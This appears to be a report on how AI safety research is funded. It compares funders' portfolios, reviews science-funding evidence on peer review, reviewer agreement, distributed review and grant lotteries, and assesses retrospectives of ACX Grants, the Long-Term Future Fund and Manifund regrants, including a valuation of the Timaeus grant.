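Developmental interpretability, which studies how structures form inside a model during training, is the clearest case of a difference from Coefficient's portfolio. Arb names only Manifund, SFF and EA Funds as its funders, and estimates that 10 to 50 people work on it. That difference held in 2025 but no longer does. Manifund points out that Timaeus, the agenda's main research group, merged with Resolution, which then received the $160m grant from Coefficient.

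SFF also supports at least three of Arb's six multi-agent agendas, and Arb does not name Coefficient as a funder of any of those three. One of them treats human values as part of practices and institutions that AI should join, rather than as goals to write down for it. OpenAI and ARIA, a British government research agency, also fund that agenda, and Google DeepMind also funds the other two. Because the three agendas have other, varied funders, they depend less on SFF's process than developmental interpretability did on the small funders.

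The acausal research that Manifund's regrantors supported is stranger. It concerns how AI systems should treat other agents that they can't affect but whose decisions may be linked to their own. Three regrantors gave all of the $80,000 the project raised on Manifund. Thomas Larsen gave half of it, after asking several people he trusted and hearing only good things. Regranting is supposed to find contrarian research in this way, though the project may also have had money from elsewhere.

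Regrantors say more explicitly that they are filling gaps when they fund organisations that serve the field. Larsen and Lauren Mangla both wrote that Lightcone Infrastructure struggles to get money from the usual funders, and Gavin Leech said something similar about groups like Apart Research, which runs hackathons for newcomers. Lightcone did get $1.3m from SFF in 2025. A project that is unpopular with the largest funder can still be a favorite of several judges at smaller ones.

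### Agendas missing from every portfolio

A blank funder entry on Arb's map doesn't reliably mean that nobody funds the agenda, as control and agent foundations show. Corrigibility is a better example of a real gap. Arb's two corrigibility entries name no funder, and none of the 2025 grants in the comparison is clearly for it, though Wentworth and Lorell have worked on it. One person who thought the agenda was neglected has since done more for it than SFF's twelve Recommenders or Manifund's 14 regrantors had, through the Corrigibility Research Fund, which has made about $207,000 of grants and prizes.

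Steven Byrnes's brain-like AGI safety agenda is also missing from all three portfolios, though the Astera Institute funds it. Byrnes studies how the brain produces social and moral instincts and whether AI could have something similar. About four people work on the human-like biases of learning systems, and they rely on Google DeepMind and universities. Research on how stories about AI shape the models trained on them has funding that Arb describes only as unclear and niche. A few hundred thousand dollars would make a large difference in any of these areas, though none has a large group waiting for a grant.

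The map can't show ideas that nobody has been paid to develop, because they usually have no papers, staff or name. Arb says it tries to include early and unclear work but mostly captures research that people can already write up. Lists of successful grants have the same limitation. Finding the missing agendas would require the applications that every funder rejected, sorted by agenda, and no funder publishes those. Manifund comes closest because its proposals stay public even if nobody funds them, but it only shows the unusual ideas that people choose to post there.

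## What does science funding show about reviewers and lotteries?

AI safety funders don't publish their rejected applications, but several science funders have let researchers study theirs. Some have assigned reviewers at random or judged the same proposals in two ways, which makes it easier to separate the effect of the method from the quality of the applicants. Most of this research concerns peer review, in which scientists score other scientists' proposals and the funder averages the scores or asks a panel to discuss them.

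### Do reviewers mark down novel ideas?

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran an experiment in a grant competition at an American medical school. They randomly assigned each of 142 researchers about 15 of the 150 proposals to score from 1 to 10, which produced 2,130 scores. The reviewers didn't know who had written a proposal or who else was scoring it.

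A librarian labelled each proposal with standard medical subject terms, and the researchers measured novelty by counting the pairs of those terms that had never appeared together in the medical literature. Scores rose with novelty up to a point, but the most novel fifth of proposals scored markedly lower. A straight line fitted to the data puts the most novel proposals 2.7 points below the least novel, but it doesn't show the early rise.

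This is weaker evidence than the design suggests, because an experimenter can randomise who reads a proposal but not how novel it is. The novelty result comes from 689 of the scores and depends on statistical controls for factors such as the author's publications and the proposal's field. Boudreau and colleagues concede that very novel proposals may really be worse on average. Even if they are, a funder looking for hits might still want them.

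The randomisation does support another finding, that judges gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise. This counts against the idea that specialists will champion their own field. The closest judges scored proposals about one point lower than the most distant judges did, probably because specialists notice more flaws. Adding an agent-foundations researcher to a panel might therefore make it harsher on the average agent-foundations proposal. The researcher could still help the best ones, because the closest experts seemed to rank the strongest proposals more meaningfully than a larger, less expert group did, though nobody could observe the proposals' true quality.

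Judges also respond to each other. In *Conservatism Gets Funded?*, Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2021) recruited 369 evaluators to score 97 medical proposals on eight- or nine-point scales. Most evaluators then saw invented scores, supposedly from other reviewers, and could revise their own. Those who saw lower scores cut theirs by 0.76 points on average, while those who saw higher scores raised theirs by 0.45. If criticism is more persuasive than praise, discussion will hurt a project that has one fan and several doubters.

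Part of that gap comes from the experiment's design. Someone who has already given a proposal 8 out of 9 has little chance of seeing a higher score, so the enthusiasts mostly saw lower ones. Among evaluators who started with middling scores and could be shown either higher or lower ones, the average cut was 0.63 and the average rise 0.56, which are too close to treat as different. The evidence is stronger that people move some way towards what they think others believe. At the rate in this experiment, an evaluator who gives a project 8 and then sees much lower scores will end up a little above 7, and will probably still want to fund it.

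### How much do reviewers agree?

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) spent more than $27bn on competitive grants in 2017. Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) recreated its review process with 43 reviewers and 25 applications in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*. The outcome seemed to depend more on who read an application than on what it proposed. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, each reviewer was consistent, but reviewers who found the same number of weaknesses gave very different scores. The S-process partly avoids this problem by comparing each Recommender's estimates only with that person's other estimates.

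Discussion made the reviewers look more reliable than they were. In slides about the project, Carnes and Pier (2017) reported agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08. After discussion, agreement was 0.67 among members of the same panel but −0.05 between panels. A funder that runs only one panel would see its members agree and wouldn't learn that another panel would have chosen differently.

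A much larger set of real decisions shows low agreement too. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. They estimated reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications and not from who happened to review them. For a single reviewer, it ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 across the funders. If one reviewer's reliability is *r*, the average of *n* reviewers has a reliability of

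*nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Reaching 0.75, the usual standard for good reliability, would take 8 to 14 reviewers per application. The funders averaged three to five.

At an *r* of 0.2, the average score of twelve judges has a reliability of 0.75. If AI safety judges agree about as much as Norwegian reviewers do, the average of SFF's twelve Recommenders is about as reliable as a careful funder could ask for, while the average of the three on the Freedom Track has a reliability of only 0.43. A reliable panel can still be wrong, because reliability only measures whether a similar panel would give similar scores.

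The same figure limits how much these reviewers' mistakes could have overlapped. If two reviewers' scores correlate at only 0.2, their errors can't correlate much above 0.2, because shared errors would also make their scores agree. Twelve such reviewers would be worth at least 3.75 fully independent ones. Reviewers in ordinary science therefore seem fairly independent of one another. AI safety judges may be less independent, in which case they would agree more without being more accurate.

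Hesselberg and colleagues also looked for the causes of disagreement, but more than half of its variation had no identified cause. Stable differences between reviewers explained only 3%. Reviewers chosen for their expertise in the subject disagreed about 15% more than general panel members. Choosing subject experts is therefore unlikely to produce consensus, but it suits a funder that wants its judges to see different things.

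*Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions under EU's Seventh Framework* found high agreement among the experts, usually three, who judged each proposal for a European research program. But most of those proposals received high scores. When nearly everything scores between 80 and 95 out of 100, reviewers' scores for each proposal will be close even if they would rank the proposals quite differently.

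### Do good scores predict good research?

Reviewers could disagree a lot and still be right on average. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, a review of the evidence, describes an analysis of 130,000 NIH grants that supports this. Grants that reviewers scored one standard deviation worse had 15% fewer citations, 19% fewer high-impact publications and 14% fewer follow-on patents.

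Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the same data for the 102,740 grants that had scored in the best 20%, and found that the scores poorly predicted which of those would be productive. When two grants from this group differed in productivity, the more productive one had the better score about 54% of the time.

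The two results are compatible. Most of the predictive power within that group comes from the top 2% of scores. There is almost none between 2% and 20%, and the NIH usually has to draw its funding line between 10% and 20%. Even the result for the top 2% may partly reflect fame, since well-known scientists tend to get better scores and more citations.

Lindner and Nakamura (2015), in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, argue that studies like these are a poor test of peer review. They worked at the NIH's own review centre, so they had an interest in the answer, but their objections are good. The data include only funded grants, so reviewers get no credit for any hopeless proposals they correctly rejected. The few grants that the NIH funded despite worse scores were not typical of proposals with those scores, and NIH institutes asked applicants to fix problems that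 reviewers had found. The evidence is therefore consistent with reviewers being good at rejecting weak proposals but bad at ranking strong ones.

### Applicants judging one another

Observatories have tried to get more reviewers by asking applicants to review each other's proposals. *Telescope time without tears* (Merrifield and Saari, 2009) proposed this method, now called distributed review, when one co-author had 113 applications for telescope time to assess. Each applicant judges a few of the other proposals, so the number of reviewers grows with the number of applications.

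The largest test is at ALMA, a radio telescope array in Chile that gets about 1,700 proposals a year and can accept roughly one in seven. Since 2021, each team applying has had to name a member to rank ten proposals from best to worst, without discussion. If that person doesn't finish, ALMA rejects the team's own proposal. *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA* (Carpenter and Corvillón, 2026) compares the new system with the old panels across more than 20,000 proposals. The table shows the paper's main results, with an added column for random rankings. A dash means no figure.

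| | Panels before discussion | Panels after discussion | Applicants judging alone | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical spread of a proposal's ranks | 2.59 | 2.40 | 2.63 | – |
| Proposals ranked both best and worst | – | 17% | 26% | 41% |
| Two reviewers put two proposals in the same order | 56–57% | 63–71% | 56–57% | 50% |
| Scientific keywords found among the top 15% | – | 87% | 87% | – |
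| Narrower topics found among the top 15% | – | 75% | 79% | – |

(The panel figures in the first two rows come from simulations that turn the panels' scores into rankings of ten.)

Reviewers working alone agree a little more than by chance. Two reviewers put a pair of proposals in the same order 56% or 57% of the time. If scores follow a bell curve, that implies a correlation of about 0.2 between reviewers, the same as in Norway. Students and senior astronomers agreed with each other almost as often as with their own peers.

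The last two rows bear most directly on whether more judges widen the search. ALMA went from about 150 reviewers a year to more than 1,000, many of them much younger, and the range of topics among the top-ranked proposals hardly changed. But these measures are too blunt to show a mild preference for safe ideas. Even if ALMA picked 15% of its proposals at random, a keyword with 20 proposals would appear among the winners 96% of the time. An unusual proposal on a common topic wouldn't register either. ALMA also started hiding applicants' names from reviewers when it made the change, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the new reviewer pool.

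Another reason not to expect much change is that ALMA combines all ten rankings into one, so a proposal with one passionate supporter does badly under either system. Adding judges to an average makes the result more stable, but not necessarily less conventional.

The European Southern Observatory ran a smaller trial in which 172 volunteers judged each other's proposals while the usual committee made the real decisions. Kerzendorf, Patat and colleagues (2020), in *Distributed peer review enhanced with natural language processing and machine learning*, repeatedly picked two separate groups of three reviewers for each proposal. When one group put a proposal in the top quarter, the other also put it there about 40% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, and put it in the bottom quarter about 10% of the time. The observatory's committee members had shown the same level of agreement before their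 meetings.

### The Volkswagen Foundation's two lists

Choosing research grants is closer to what AI safety funders do than allocating telescope time. The Volkswagen Foundation, Germany's largest private research funder, had a panel of eight and a group of 323 applicants judge the same 140 proposals in the humanities and cultural studies. *Applicants as reviewers* reports that the applicants chose ten, the panel chose eleven, and only three were on both lists. Two random lists of those lengths would share 0.8 proposals on average, so the two groups agreed somewhat, but most of the money would have gone to different people.

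The applicants' list was also unstable. When the researchers redrew the reviews at random 500 times, an average of 5.5 of the ten winners kept their places. Differences between reviewers accounted for 20% of the variation in scores, and differences between proposals for only 9%. The Research on Research Institute (RoRI) ran the study, and its *Democratising funding evaluation* points out that eight of the applicants' ten choices reached the panel's final stage. The applicants and the panel could apparently both find the strong proposals, as at the NIH, but disagreed about which were the strongest.

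Each reviewer spent about 60% less time reviewing, or 87% less including the panel meeting. But the total work increased, because each proposal received at least three times as much attention, and it moved from eight panellists to hundreds of applicants. The applicants didn't seem to mind much, as 83% of those who won and 60% of those who lost were positive about taking part again, and applications rose by 18% in the next trial. Both groups of judges gave originality more weight than any other criterion, but that doesn't show which group chose the more original proposals.

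Distributed review also gives applicants a reason to mark down their rivals. At ALMA this would gain them very little, because each reviewer ranks only ten of about 1,700 proposals and hundreds can win. In a round with 30 applicants and five grants, a reviewer who ranked ten proposals would be ranking a third of the field, so marking down rivals could help more.

### Drawing lots

A partial lottery is based on the premise that reviewers can't reliably rank good proposals. Reviewers reject proposals that fall below a quality bar, and the funder draws the winners at random from the rest. If 30 proposals pass and there is money for ten, each has a one-in-three chance. A sound but unusual proposal that reviewers would have ranked 25th, too low to be funded, then has the same chance as their top choice.

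*Research Funding* argues for a lottery of this kind, using the reanalysis of NIH scores and two earlier studies that together covered about 1,900 applications. If scores barely predict results near the funding line, ignoring them there does little harm. The same evidence suggests funding the top 2% outright, because scores do seem to predict results there.

In a funding lottery, the quality bar matters more than the random draw. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund the weaker applications 81% to 82% of the time, but agreed on the strongest only 33% to 35% of the time. Chance accounts for some of this gap, because two reviewers will often agree to reject an application when most fall below the bar. Still, the gap is consistent with reviewers being better at screening applications than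 at ranking them.

Screening also limits how much a partial lottery helps contrarian projects, because most judges would decline them and they would usually not reach the draw. The lottery mainly helps proposals that everyone finds acceptable but nobody ranks first. The champion rule helps proposals that one judge loves and the rest would reject. A funder could combine the two by letting any one judge enter a proposal in the draw.

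New Zealand's Health Research Council has used lotteries since 2013, and the Swiss National Science Foundation uses them to choose between proposals too close to rank. This shows that funders can accept lotteries, but it does not show that lotteries select better research.

In 2022 the British Academy began drawing lots to award its £10,000 small grants in the humanities and social sciences, and it has extended the trial to 2028. According to its published figures, researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage went from 13% to 19% of applicants and from 11% to 17% of winners.

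Most of that change seems to have come from their share of applications, which rose from 13% to 19%. If their share of awards had grown only in proportion, it would have risen from 11% to about 16%, and it actually reached 17%. The lottery may have attracted people who expected an ordinary panel to overlook them, but the Academy had no comparison group, and other things may have changed over those years. *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (Times Higher Education, 2025) reports that rejected applicants also accepted the result more readily.

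It is less clear whether a lottery saves money. Reviewers no longer have to rank the good proposals, but they still have to read every proposal, and applicants still have to write them. If the lottery attracts a third more applicants for the same number of grants, applicants will together spend a third more time writing, and more of them will fail.

None of these figures measures novelty. The closest evidence comes from the Volkswagen Foundation, which in 2017 began using a lottery alongside peer review in a program for "exceptionally daring new ideas". Times Higher Education's *German funder sees early success in grant-by-lottery trial* (2020) reports that winners thought the draw supported risky research and gave niche subjects a better chance. But winners are not neutral judges, and it was too early to know whether the lottery had led to more breakthroughs, so the case that lotteries fund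 more novel research is still mostly theoretical.

### Letting one reviewer rescue a proposal

Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, attribute some of science funders' caution to averaging reviewers' scores. Novel ideas are less likely to get consistently high ratings, and under averaging a proposal with scores of 9, 4 and 4 loses to one with three 6s. A rescue rule would let the reviewer who gave the 9 fund the proposal anyway. Denmark's Villum Experiment lets a single reviewer do this, which makes it the closest match to the champion rule in science funding.

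ALMA's rankings show why a funder has to limit how many proposals it accepts because a single reviewer ranked them first. Each proposal has ten reviewers, and each reviewer ranks ten proposals, so there are as many first-place rankings as proposals. Since 26% of proposals were ranked both best and worst, at least that many were some reviewer's first choice, but ALMA can accept only about 15%. Guaranteeing acceptance for one in every 20 first-place rankings, drawn at random, would fill about 80 of the roughly 240 available places.

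It is harder to tell whether the lone enthusiast is usually right. Suppose scores follow a bell curve, different reviewers' scores correlate at 0.2, and one reviewer rates a proposal two standard deviations above average. Our best guess from that score alone is that the proposal's quality is 0.9 standard deviations above average. If nine other reviewers then rate it average, the guess falls to 0.3. Under these assumptions, a rescue rule would fund proposals that are only slightly better than average.

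That calculation treats all disagreement among reviewers as error. If the enthusiast understands something the other nine can't judge, as in the venture capital model, their lack of interest is no reason to lower the estimate. Low agreement could come from error or from private insight, and the agreement studies can't show which. Boudreau's finding about the closest experts slightly supports private insight. A proper test would be to fund some rescued proposals and some ordinary ones and compare the results several years later, preferably using judges who don't know which were which.

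### What carries over to AI safety?

Reviewers probably disagree a lot in AI safety too, since they do in medicine, astronomy and the humanities. The recommendation to use lotteries suits AI safety less well, because some of its funding rounds are much less selective than the NIH. A funder that can support about half of its applicants, as SFF did in 2026, mainly needs to recognise weak proposals, which reviewers seem to do fairly well. A lottery makes more sense for a round like grantmaking.ai's first, which had money for only 33 of the 91 projects its reviewers endorsed. A lottery among those 91 would have given each a 36% chance.

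AI safety is also too small a field for the blind reviewing used in most of these trials, because reviewers could often guess who had written a proposal. In Lane's experiment, judges moved towards the opinions of supposed colleagues even though those colleagues were anonymous. An AI safety judge who sees doubts from a friend or a respected researcher may move further. Distributed review would have a similar problem, because many applicants would be ranking friends, former colleagues or direct rivals.

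A funder may not want to hide applicants' names even where it can. Many AI safety grants pay for someone's time, and the main question is whether that person is likely to do good work. A judge who has worked with the applicant has information that no anonymous proposal contains. These experiments can't show how useful that information is, or how much favoritism comes with it, because they were designed to remove both. A lottery also suits a first grant of a few months much better than a renewal, since an established team can't plan around a one-in-three chance of keeping its salaries.

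Researchers can crudely check the NIH's scores against citations and patents. In AI safety, citations would favor the agendas that already have the most researchers, so a new funder's contrarian choices would score badly even if they were right. A lottery would also need a separate check for harm before the draw, because a project that might speed up dangerous capabilities could pass an ordinary quality check.

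The best reason for an AI safety funder to try a lottery may be that it would make later evaluation much easier. When judges choose the winners, nobody can tell whether a successful grantee needed the money or would have done well without it. A lottery lets the funder compare winners with losers fairly, because chance decided who got the money. A few dozen grants can be enough if the outcome is common. For example, if grants raised the share of applicants still working on AI safety a year later from 50% to 80%, a funder with about 40 winners and 40 losers would have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. This would show whether grants were keeping people in the field, though not whether their research was any good.

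## What became of the projects they funded?

AI safety funders rarely choose grantees by lottery, so evaluating how their grants turned out requires cruder methods. Some funders ask grantees how things went, while others search the web for results or write about the grants they are proudest of.

### ACX Grants

Scott Alexander has published the longest public follow-up, which covers ACX Grants, the grant program of his blog Astral Codex Ten. The program takes proposals on almost any subject, from chicken welfare to repairing the brain after a stroke, and AI safety is a small part of it. *ACX Grants Results* reports 656 applications in the first round, in late 2021. Alexander consulted many reviewers but made the final choices himself.

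Some reviewers tried to guess what other funders had done. They argued that a smart applicant would already have applied to the funder that best suited the project, and would need Alexander's money only if that funder had said no. Alexander rejected a few marginal projects on this reasoning. This reasoning makes one funder's rejection count twice, which is bad for a contrarian project seeking a second opinion.

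About a year later, ACX grantees rated their own progress out of 10, with 5 meaning about as well as expected. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Project Updates* gives scores for 33 of 40 projects, with 24 above 5 and five below. The average, including some private projects, was 6.5. Scott Alexander couldn't tell whether applicants had been too modest at first, were exaggerating their progress, or had really beaten expectations. One grantee who had set the project aside to work on something with much larger grants still gave it a 6.

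Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* covers the first round of grants after about three years and the second after one. Thirteen of the 40 first-round grantees and four of the 33 second-round grantees sent no update, though some of the requests had gone to spam folders. Alexander filled many of the gaps from public websites and commented on most projects, but did not grade them.

Several projects failed. A group designing open-source vaccines received $100,000 and rated itself 6 after a year, but it seemed to have mostly fizzled out, which Alexander thought had been predictable. A neuroscientist returned the money after finding that it couldn't cover the work the study needed. Alexander could find no trace of two projects from the second round. A campaign for a new voting system in Seattle lost, and the city will instead adopt an alternative that the city council had added to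 the ballot, which may or may not be an improvement.

The two rounds cost about $3m. As a sanity check on whether that was worthwhile, Alexander estimated that companies started with the grants were worth about $50m, of which a very early investor might own 5%, or $2.5m. About a fifth of the grants went to would-be companies. If the other four fifths did equally well, they were "worth" another $10m. Their equal success is an assumption, and nearly half of the $50m comes from one company, Manifold Markets.

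Alexander's lessons are discouraging for contrarian funding. Grantees with impressive credentials usually did better than small, scrappy start-ups, though Manifold was an exception. When Alexander liked an idea but couldn't see how it would pay off, it almost never did.

Seven of the 73 grants were at least partly for AI safety:

- A doctoral student given $5,000 towards interviewing for professorships got one, and now leads AI safety research at a university.
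- A newcomer in Argentina now runs the AI safety group at the University of Buenos Aires.
- A workshop on conceptual questions took place as planned.
- A fellowship for AI journalists and the training group Apart Research were both still running. Neither sent an update, and Apart seemed to need money urgently.
- Two grants, the first of them $90,000, supported policy work in Australia that became the group Good Ancestors. It gave evidence on AI safety to the Australian Senate, and Alexander thinks its achievements go a substantial way towards repaying the cost of the whole program.

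These results are mostly careers and institutions, so they are weak evidence of whether Alexander can pick good research. Two more grantees ended up in AI safety by accident, one after designing software for drug trials and the other after losing an election.

*ACX Grants Results 2025* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025) reports that a third round funded 42 of 654 applications. One unusual AI safety grant provided $5,000 for about 5,000 AI-written novels in which AI behaves well, in the hope that future models will learn from them. Alexander had first suggested the idea as a joke. The round is too recent for a follow-up like those on the earlier rounds.

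### The Long-Term Future Fund's early grants

In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere (2021), an outside evaluator, assessed 23 of the fund's early grants, from two rounds, at least two years after they were made. Sempere searched online briefly for each grantee, and left out five more grants, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest.

| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
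| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Eleven of the 23 grants (48%) met or beat expectations. If all six unknown cases also did, the figure would be 74%. Sempere warns against assuming the unknown cases failed, because some grantees with nothing online turned out to have produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

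Sempere rated a $50,000 grant for a community centre in Moscow as having met expectations, which a grant can do without achieving much if little was expected of it. Sempere relied largely on the organiser's own account and noted that the case for the grant's impact was about the same as three years earlier. The clearest success was $39,000 for Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. The average audience per video rose from about 20,000 to 107,000, but Sempere couldn't say whether the videos had produced any researchers or donors.

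Like Alexander, Sempere found that people who had experience with the kind of work they proposed did much better. A fund could respond by paying only people who have already done similar work for free. It would then succeed more often but explore less. Neither review shows that this would do more good, since experienced applicants are also more likely to find money elsewhere.

The evaluation is also weak evidence about independent judges. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019), the managers chose the 21 grantees in one of these rounds by combining separate votes with discussion aimed at consensus.

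Nobody seems to have published a similar evaluation of the fund's later grants, but its own reports record a few that did not go as planned. In their *July 2021* report, Bergal, Habryka and colleagues mention that a researcher left a project the fund had supported, and that the fund then paid someone else to continue it. They also note that Dan Hendrycks never took up a $10,000 grant for a competition to measure happiness better. By then the fund had made public reports optional for grantees, which makes it harder to find every failure.

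The FTX Future Fund collapsed before its organisers could carry out their planned review of the regrants. The results would have been hard to interpret anyway. Beckstead and colleagues reported that 11 of the 168 regrants accounted for $23m of the $31m, so any overall assessment would depend mostly on those 11. Some of the smaller projects may also have failed only because the fund collapsed. Open Philanthropy later gave $753,162 to help individual grantees with their careers after the collapse.

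### Manifund's six successes

Manifund has published more about its successes than any other regranting program. In 2026 it asked the AI model Claude to rank all its regrants in hindsight, then described six "top hits", which were the regrants ranked first to fifth and eighth. The table adds what other funders were doing at the time.

| Project | Regrants | Other funding at the time | What followed | Was it contrarian? |
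|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timaeus, developmental interpretability | $143,000 in 2023 | $455,000 from SFF within months | Merged into Resolution | Novel, but quickly popular |
| Rob Long, AI consciousness | $7,200 in 2023 | Long had not asked for any | Founded Eleos AI, which has raised over $2m | Unusual, but no sign of a refusal |
| Neuronpedia and Joseph Bloom, interpretability tools | $27,500 in 2023 | None before for Neuronpedia | Google DeepMind and Anthropic use Neuronpedia | No clear sign |
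| WMDP, a test of dangerous knowledge in AI models | $190,000 in 2024 | Unknown | The standard test in its subfield | No clear sign |
| ChinaTalk, journalism on China and AI | $38,000 in 2023–24 | No outside funding before | Five full-time staff | Yes, for most philanthropists |
| Apollo Research, tests for scheming by AI models | $335,000 in 2023 | $2m from Open Philanthropy and SFF | About 40 staff | No |

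These regrants total about $741,000. By June 2026 Manifund had made 331 regrants worth $5.1m, but only about 185 of them, worth $3.1m, came before the 2025 cycle and have had much time to produce results. The six successes account for about a quarter of that $3.1m.

Apollo is the least contrarian of the six. Manifund's *What we're funding (weeks 2-4)* (2023) says that many regrantors were independently excited about it, and Manifund acknowledges that this success is less impressive because larger funders funded Apollo first.

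Timaeus is harder to judge. Its approach was new, and Evan Hubinger knew things about the team that most funders did not. But Richardson, in *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, notes that two other respected researchers, Vanessa Kosoy and John Wentworth, had also endorsed the research agenda. In a comment on the published version, Austin Chen remembers everybody thinking that Timaeus and Apollo were obviously good, while each regrantor hoped that someone else would pay. This suggests that the regrantors agreed on the projects' merit and had trouble settling who would fund them.

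Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, also began supporting Timaeus before the merger. It gave Timaeus two grants in 2025, although Arb's map doesn't list it as a funder of developmental interpretability. One of the grants, for $1,557,000, appears in Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*.

Neuronpedia shows a different benefit of small grants. It began as a game, and its creator later turned it into open-source tools for studying the inside of AI models. Whoever gave the first $2,500 judged its creator well but could hardly have foreseen those tools. The project later received money from SFF, the Long-Term Future Fund and others.

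Joel Becker made the regrant to Long and contributed to ChinaTalk's. *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor* lists all eight of Becker's early grants, totaling about $51,000, which makes it a better test than a list of successes. Becker believed Open Philanthropy had more or less passed on two of the projects. Two others, ChinaTalk and a campaign for a moratorium on frontier AI, were difficult to support with philanthropic money. Three people, including Long, asked for funding only because of Becker.

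One of the two projects that Open Philanthropy had apparently passed on was Good Ancestors, Greg Sadler's policy group in Australia, which Alexander considers a standout and gave another $65,000 in 2025. It may be the best-documented contrarian success on any of these lists, although the praise comes from one of its funders. Counting Long and ChinaTalk, at least three of Becker's eight grants went to people who have since done notable work. That is an impressive record for $51,000, but Becker was only one of 16 regrantors that year. Most of these successes were also in policy, journalism or the study of AI consciousness, so they provide little evidence about contrarian approaches to making AI safe.

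### Regrants that worked out less well

In 2025, shortly after joining Manifund's staff, Richardson picked three of Manifund's regrants as favorites and three as poorer fits in *What makes a good "regrant"?*. The favorites were Timaeus, ChinaTalk and a review of AI safety research. They cost about $189,000 in total, while the poorer fits cost $550,000.

The first grant was $200,000 for a confidential benchmark by Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI. Richardson worried that it might speed up AI capabilities, and there was little public information to settle the question. The second was $250,000 from Dan Hendrycks for a publication run by the Center for AI Safety, which he directs. Richardson thought that a donor who wanted to support the Center could have given it the money directly. Hendrycks objected that the publication was only a few weeks old, and suggested the WMDP test as a fairer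 example of the same kind of grant. Manifund now lists that test among its successes.

The third was $100,000 for SaferAI, a French research group that Richardson feared was growing too fast for its leaders' experience. Adam Gleave, who made the regrant, still supported it, partly because SaferAI couldn't take Open Philanthropy's money.

None of these three projects failed. Manifund complained that the regrants were large, usually came from one very busy person, and went to organisations that already had money. Even the favourites had some disappointments. The research review's 2024 edition got about half as many upvotes as the previous one, and a planned version for policymakers never appeared. Neel Nanda, who had helped fund the review, was less convinced than Richardson that it had been a particularly good grant.

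### Did the Timaeus grant grow 53-fold?

Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) values the regrants to Timaeus as if they had bought shares in a start-up, and concludes that this one success would more than repay all $5.2m that Manifund had budgeted for regranting so far.

Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023, including $143,200 from regrantors. In 2026 it merged into Resolution, which received $160m from Coefficient Giving. Manifund credits Timaeus with 20% of that, or $32m. If Timaeus had sold the same fraction of itself to donors each year, its value would have risen in line with the amount it raised:

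$32m / $599,700 ≈ 53

The regrantors' $143,200 would then be worth about $7.6m.

Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that $52m of the grant, about a third, depends on how hiring goes and how much computing power the group needs. On the $108m base alone, the stake would be worth about $5.2m, almost exactly the whole regranting budget.

Timaeus's share of the credit is also a guess. Manifund thinks roughly half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus, but credited Timaeus with only 20% to be cautious. Resolution counts Daniel Murfet, formerly Timaeus's director of research, among its senior scientific leaders. But Coefficient Giving describes the grant as support for a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, who came from the British government's AI Security Institute.

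The calculation also leaves out dilution. When a start-up sells new shares, each existing investor owns a smaller part of it. If Timaeus had sold 20% of itself in each of 2024, 2025 and 2026, the 2023 investors would have kept 0.8³, or 51%, of their original stake. The table shows how much the answer depends on these choices.

| Value of the regrantors' stake | 10% credit to Timaeus | 20% credit | 50% credit |
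|---|---|---|---|
| Full $160m | $3.8m | $7.6m | $19.1m |
| $108m base | $2.6m | $5.2m | $12.9m |
| $108m base, with dilution | $1.3m | $2.6m | $6.6m |

Every figure in the table is many times what the regrantors paid, but the figures measure how much money an organisation raised, not how much good it did. Resolution plans to spend heavily on computing power and pay well above usual nonprofit salaries, while a theorist who made a major discovery on the same $80,000 a year would show no growth by this method. Funding for the whole field has also grown. Coefficient expects to give more than twice as much to AI work in 2026 as in 2025, so a group could raise far more without becoming any better.

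Fundraising can also be an unreliable sign of success. In 2022 Alexander thought the most important result of ACX Grants might be the larger grants several projects went on to win from the FTX Future Fund. FTX went bankrupt soon afterwards.

The measure is circular for contrarian research. It treats a project as a success when Coefficient, the largest funder, backs it, so a regrantor scores best by predicting what Coefficient will want to fund in three years. A project that Coefficient never funds will look like a failure, even if its ideas are right.

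The credit the regrants deserve also depends on what other funders would have done. Richardson thought Timaeus would probably have found money without them, though several months later. Jesse Hoogland, its founder, agrees that the money let the team start months earlier, and is fairly sure that the public endorsement helped win over SFF and others. If there was a one-in-ten chance that Timaeus would never have started without the regrants, they would deserve about $760,000 of credit on Manifund's own valuation, plus something for the time saved. That is over five times their cost, which makes them very good grants, but it equals only about a seventh of the regranting budget.

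By the same arithmetic, SFF's $455,000 in 2023 would now be worth $24m, over three times as much as the regrantors' stake but less than SFF gave away in 2025 alone. One success can pay for Manifund's entire program partly because the program is small.

In hits-based giving, one grant can reasonably provide most of the value. But we can't tell from one hit how often the same judges would find another. If Hubinger had been too busy to look at Timaeus, the case for the whole program would look much weaker, even though the other regrantors' judgment would have been no worse.

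### What would a fair test need?

The published retrospectives differ in what they count and who does the judging.

| Retrospective | Grants covered | Who judged | Information received | Categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACX, first round after one year | 40 | Grantees | 33 public scores | 1 to 10 |
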